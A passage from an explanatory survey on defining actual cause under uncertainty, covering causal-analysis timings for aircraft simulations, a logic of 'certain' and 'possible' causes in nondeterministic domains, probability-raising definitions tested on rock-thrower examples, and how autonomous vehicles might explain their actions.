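| Car in a valley | 27,547 | 18 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Lunar lander | 47,915 | 39 seconds | 10 seconds |
| F-16 reaching a set speed | 13,842 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 6.6 minutes |
| F-16 reaching a set altitude | 6,535 | 2 hours 4 minutes | 5.3 minutes |

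Grouping is a large improvement, but the F-16 results still take too long to produce for a conversation with a passenger. The F-16 chains had fewer states than the lunar lander's but took much longer to process, because they were deeper and branched less.

The causes also need interpreting, because a pilot would want an explanation rather than a list of numbers. In one F-16 simulation, the algorithm identified a state with an altitude of 1,293 feet, an airspeed of 610 and a particular set of angles and forces. The researchers explained that turbulence had made the aircraft climb too fast, and the autopilot's abrupt correction had broken the limit on G-force.

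These tests used randomly generated probabilities to imitate noise, so the results measure how fast the algorithms are but are little help in understanding what makes real aircraft fail. The method also can't yet handle agents that still have choices to make or can't observe everything around them.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Sometimes an investigator knows what could have happened but not how likely it was. In *A Logic of Actual Cause for Nondeterministic Domains*, Rostamigiv, Khan and colleagues extend the situation calculus to such cases. They split each event into the agent's action and the environment's reaction, which the agent can't control. An action "certainly causes" an effect if it is a cause in every possible history that ends with the effect, and "possibly causes" it if it is a cause in at least one.

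In their example, a robot sends a message and then moves through three locations. The first two are risky, and the robot may become vulnerable to interference on entering either. At the end it is vulnerable, but nobody knows when that happened:

| Action | If it became vulnerable at the first location | If it became vulnerable only at the second | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a message | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
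| Move to the first location | Direct cause | Indirect cause, because the robot had to pass through it | Certainly a cause |
| Move to the second location | Not a cause | Direct cause | Possibly a cause |
| Move to the third location | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

The history in which the robot never became vulnerable doesn't count, because the investigator knows that it did.

These verdicts reflect gaps in the record, but "possibly" covers everything from a remote chance to near certainty. Suppose the risk of becoming vulnerable was 10% at the first location and 50% at the second. The probability that the robot became vulnerable at the first location is 0.1, and the probability that it became vulnerable only at the second is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Given that it ended up vulnerable, the probability that the move to the second location was a cause is 0.45 / (0.1 + 0.45), or about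 82%. An investigator who has these figures should report them.

Rostamigiv and colleagues prove that a program can reduce both kinds of question to questions about the starting situation, which are easier to answer. They acknowledge that the resulting formulas are large, so the method may be hard to use on long histories.

### Must a cause make the outcome more likely?

Fenton-Glynn's definition requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect, at least while the contingencies stay fixed. *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees* (2025) uses a simpler requirement that doesn't involve contingencies. It defines a cause as a minimal set of states, each of which makes the effect more likely once the system reaches it.

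In a variant of the example with two stone-throwers, Mary throws only if John doesn't. John's throw then lowers the probability that the window breaks from 0.8 to 0.6. But if he throws and his rock breaks the window, he plainly caused it to break. The simple requirement wrongly implies that he didn't, while Fenton-Glynn's correctly allows that he did if Mary's not throwing is a contingency, because without her rock John's throw raises the probability from 0 to 0.6.

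Raising the probability of an outcome isn't enough to make an action its cause either. If John and Mary both throw rocks at a window, Mary's throw raises the probability that it breaks from 0.6 to 0.92. But if her rock misses and John's breaks the window, her throw didn't cause the damage, even though it made it more likely.

The simple requirement is still useful for warnings. An engineer who wants a car to sound an alarm before a likely collision needs to know which states raise the risk, whether or not they cause a particular crash. But an investigator asking what caused one crash needs the contingencies. The valley example had none, so it doesn't show what they add. The 2025 work also allows for uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, by calculating the probability that a set of states meets the definition.

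There is still no settled definition of actual cause. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes a continuing cycle of proposals and counterexamples, and mentions authors who would accept several definitions rather than search for a single correct one. Accepting several seems sensible for explanations, as long as the program makes clear which question it is answering, for example whether an action made a crash more likely or whether it caused the crash.

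### What to tell the listener

Miller concluded in his survey that people generally find causes more helpful than probabilities in an explanation. A passenger would therefore get little help from an entropy of 0.72, or even from "I am 80% sure that I stopped because of the light." But when uncertainty was the reason for the action, the answer should mention it. In the building scenario, a good explanation would be "I stopped because there might be a vehicle behind the building." This holds even if there was no vehicle, because the possibility of one made the car stop.

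The answer should also separate the decision from its result. If a car brakes at a red light and slides into the junction on ice, a passenger who asks "What happened?" probably wants to hear about both the light and the ice.

An investigator needs to know the probabilities, including those the agent had at the time. In the robot example, the 82% probability helps establish where the robot probably became vulnerable. But to judge whether moving to the second location was reasonable, the investigator needs to know the 50% risk the robot faced before it moved. If the robot stored only its actions and their outcomes, the investigator would not have that figure.
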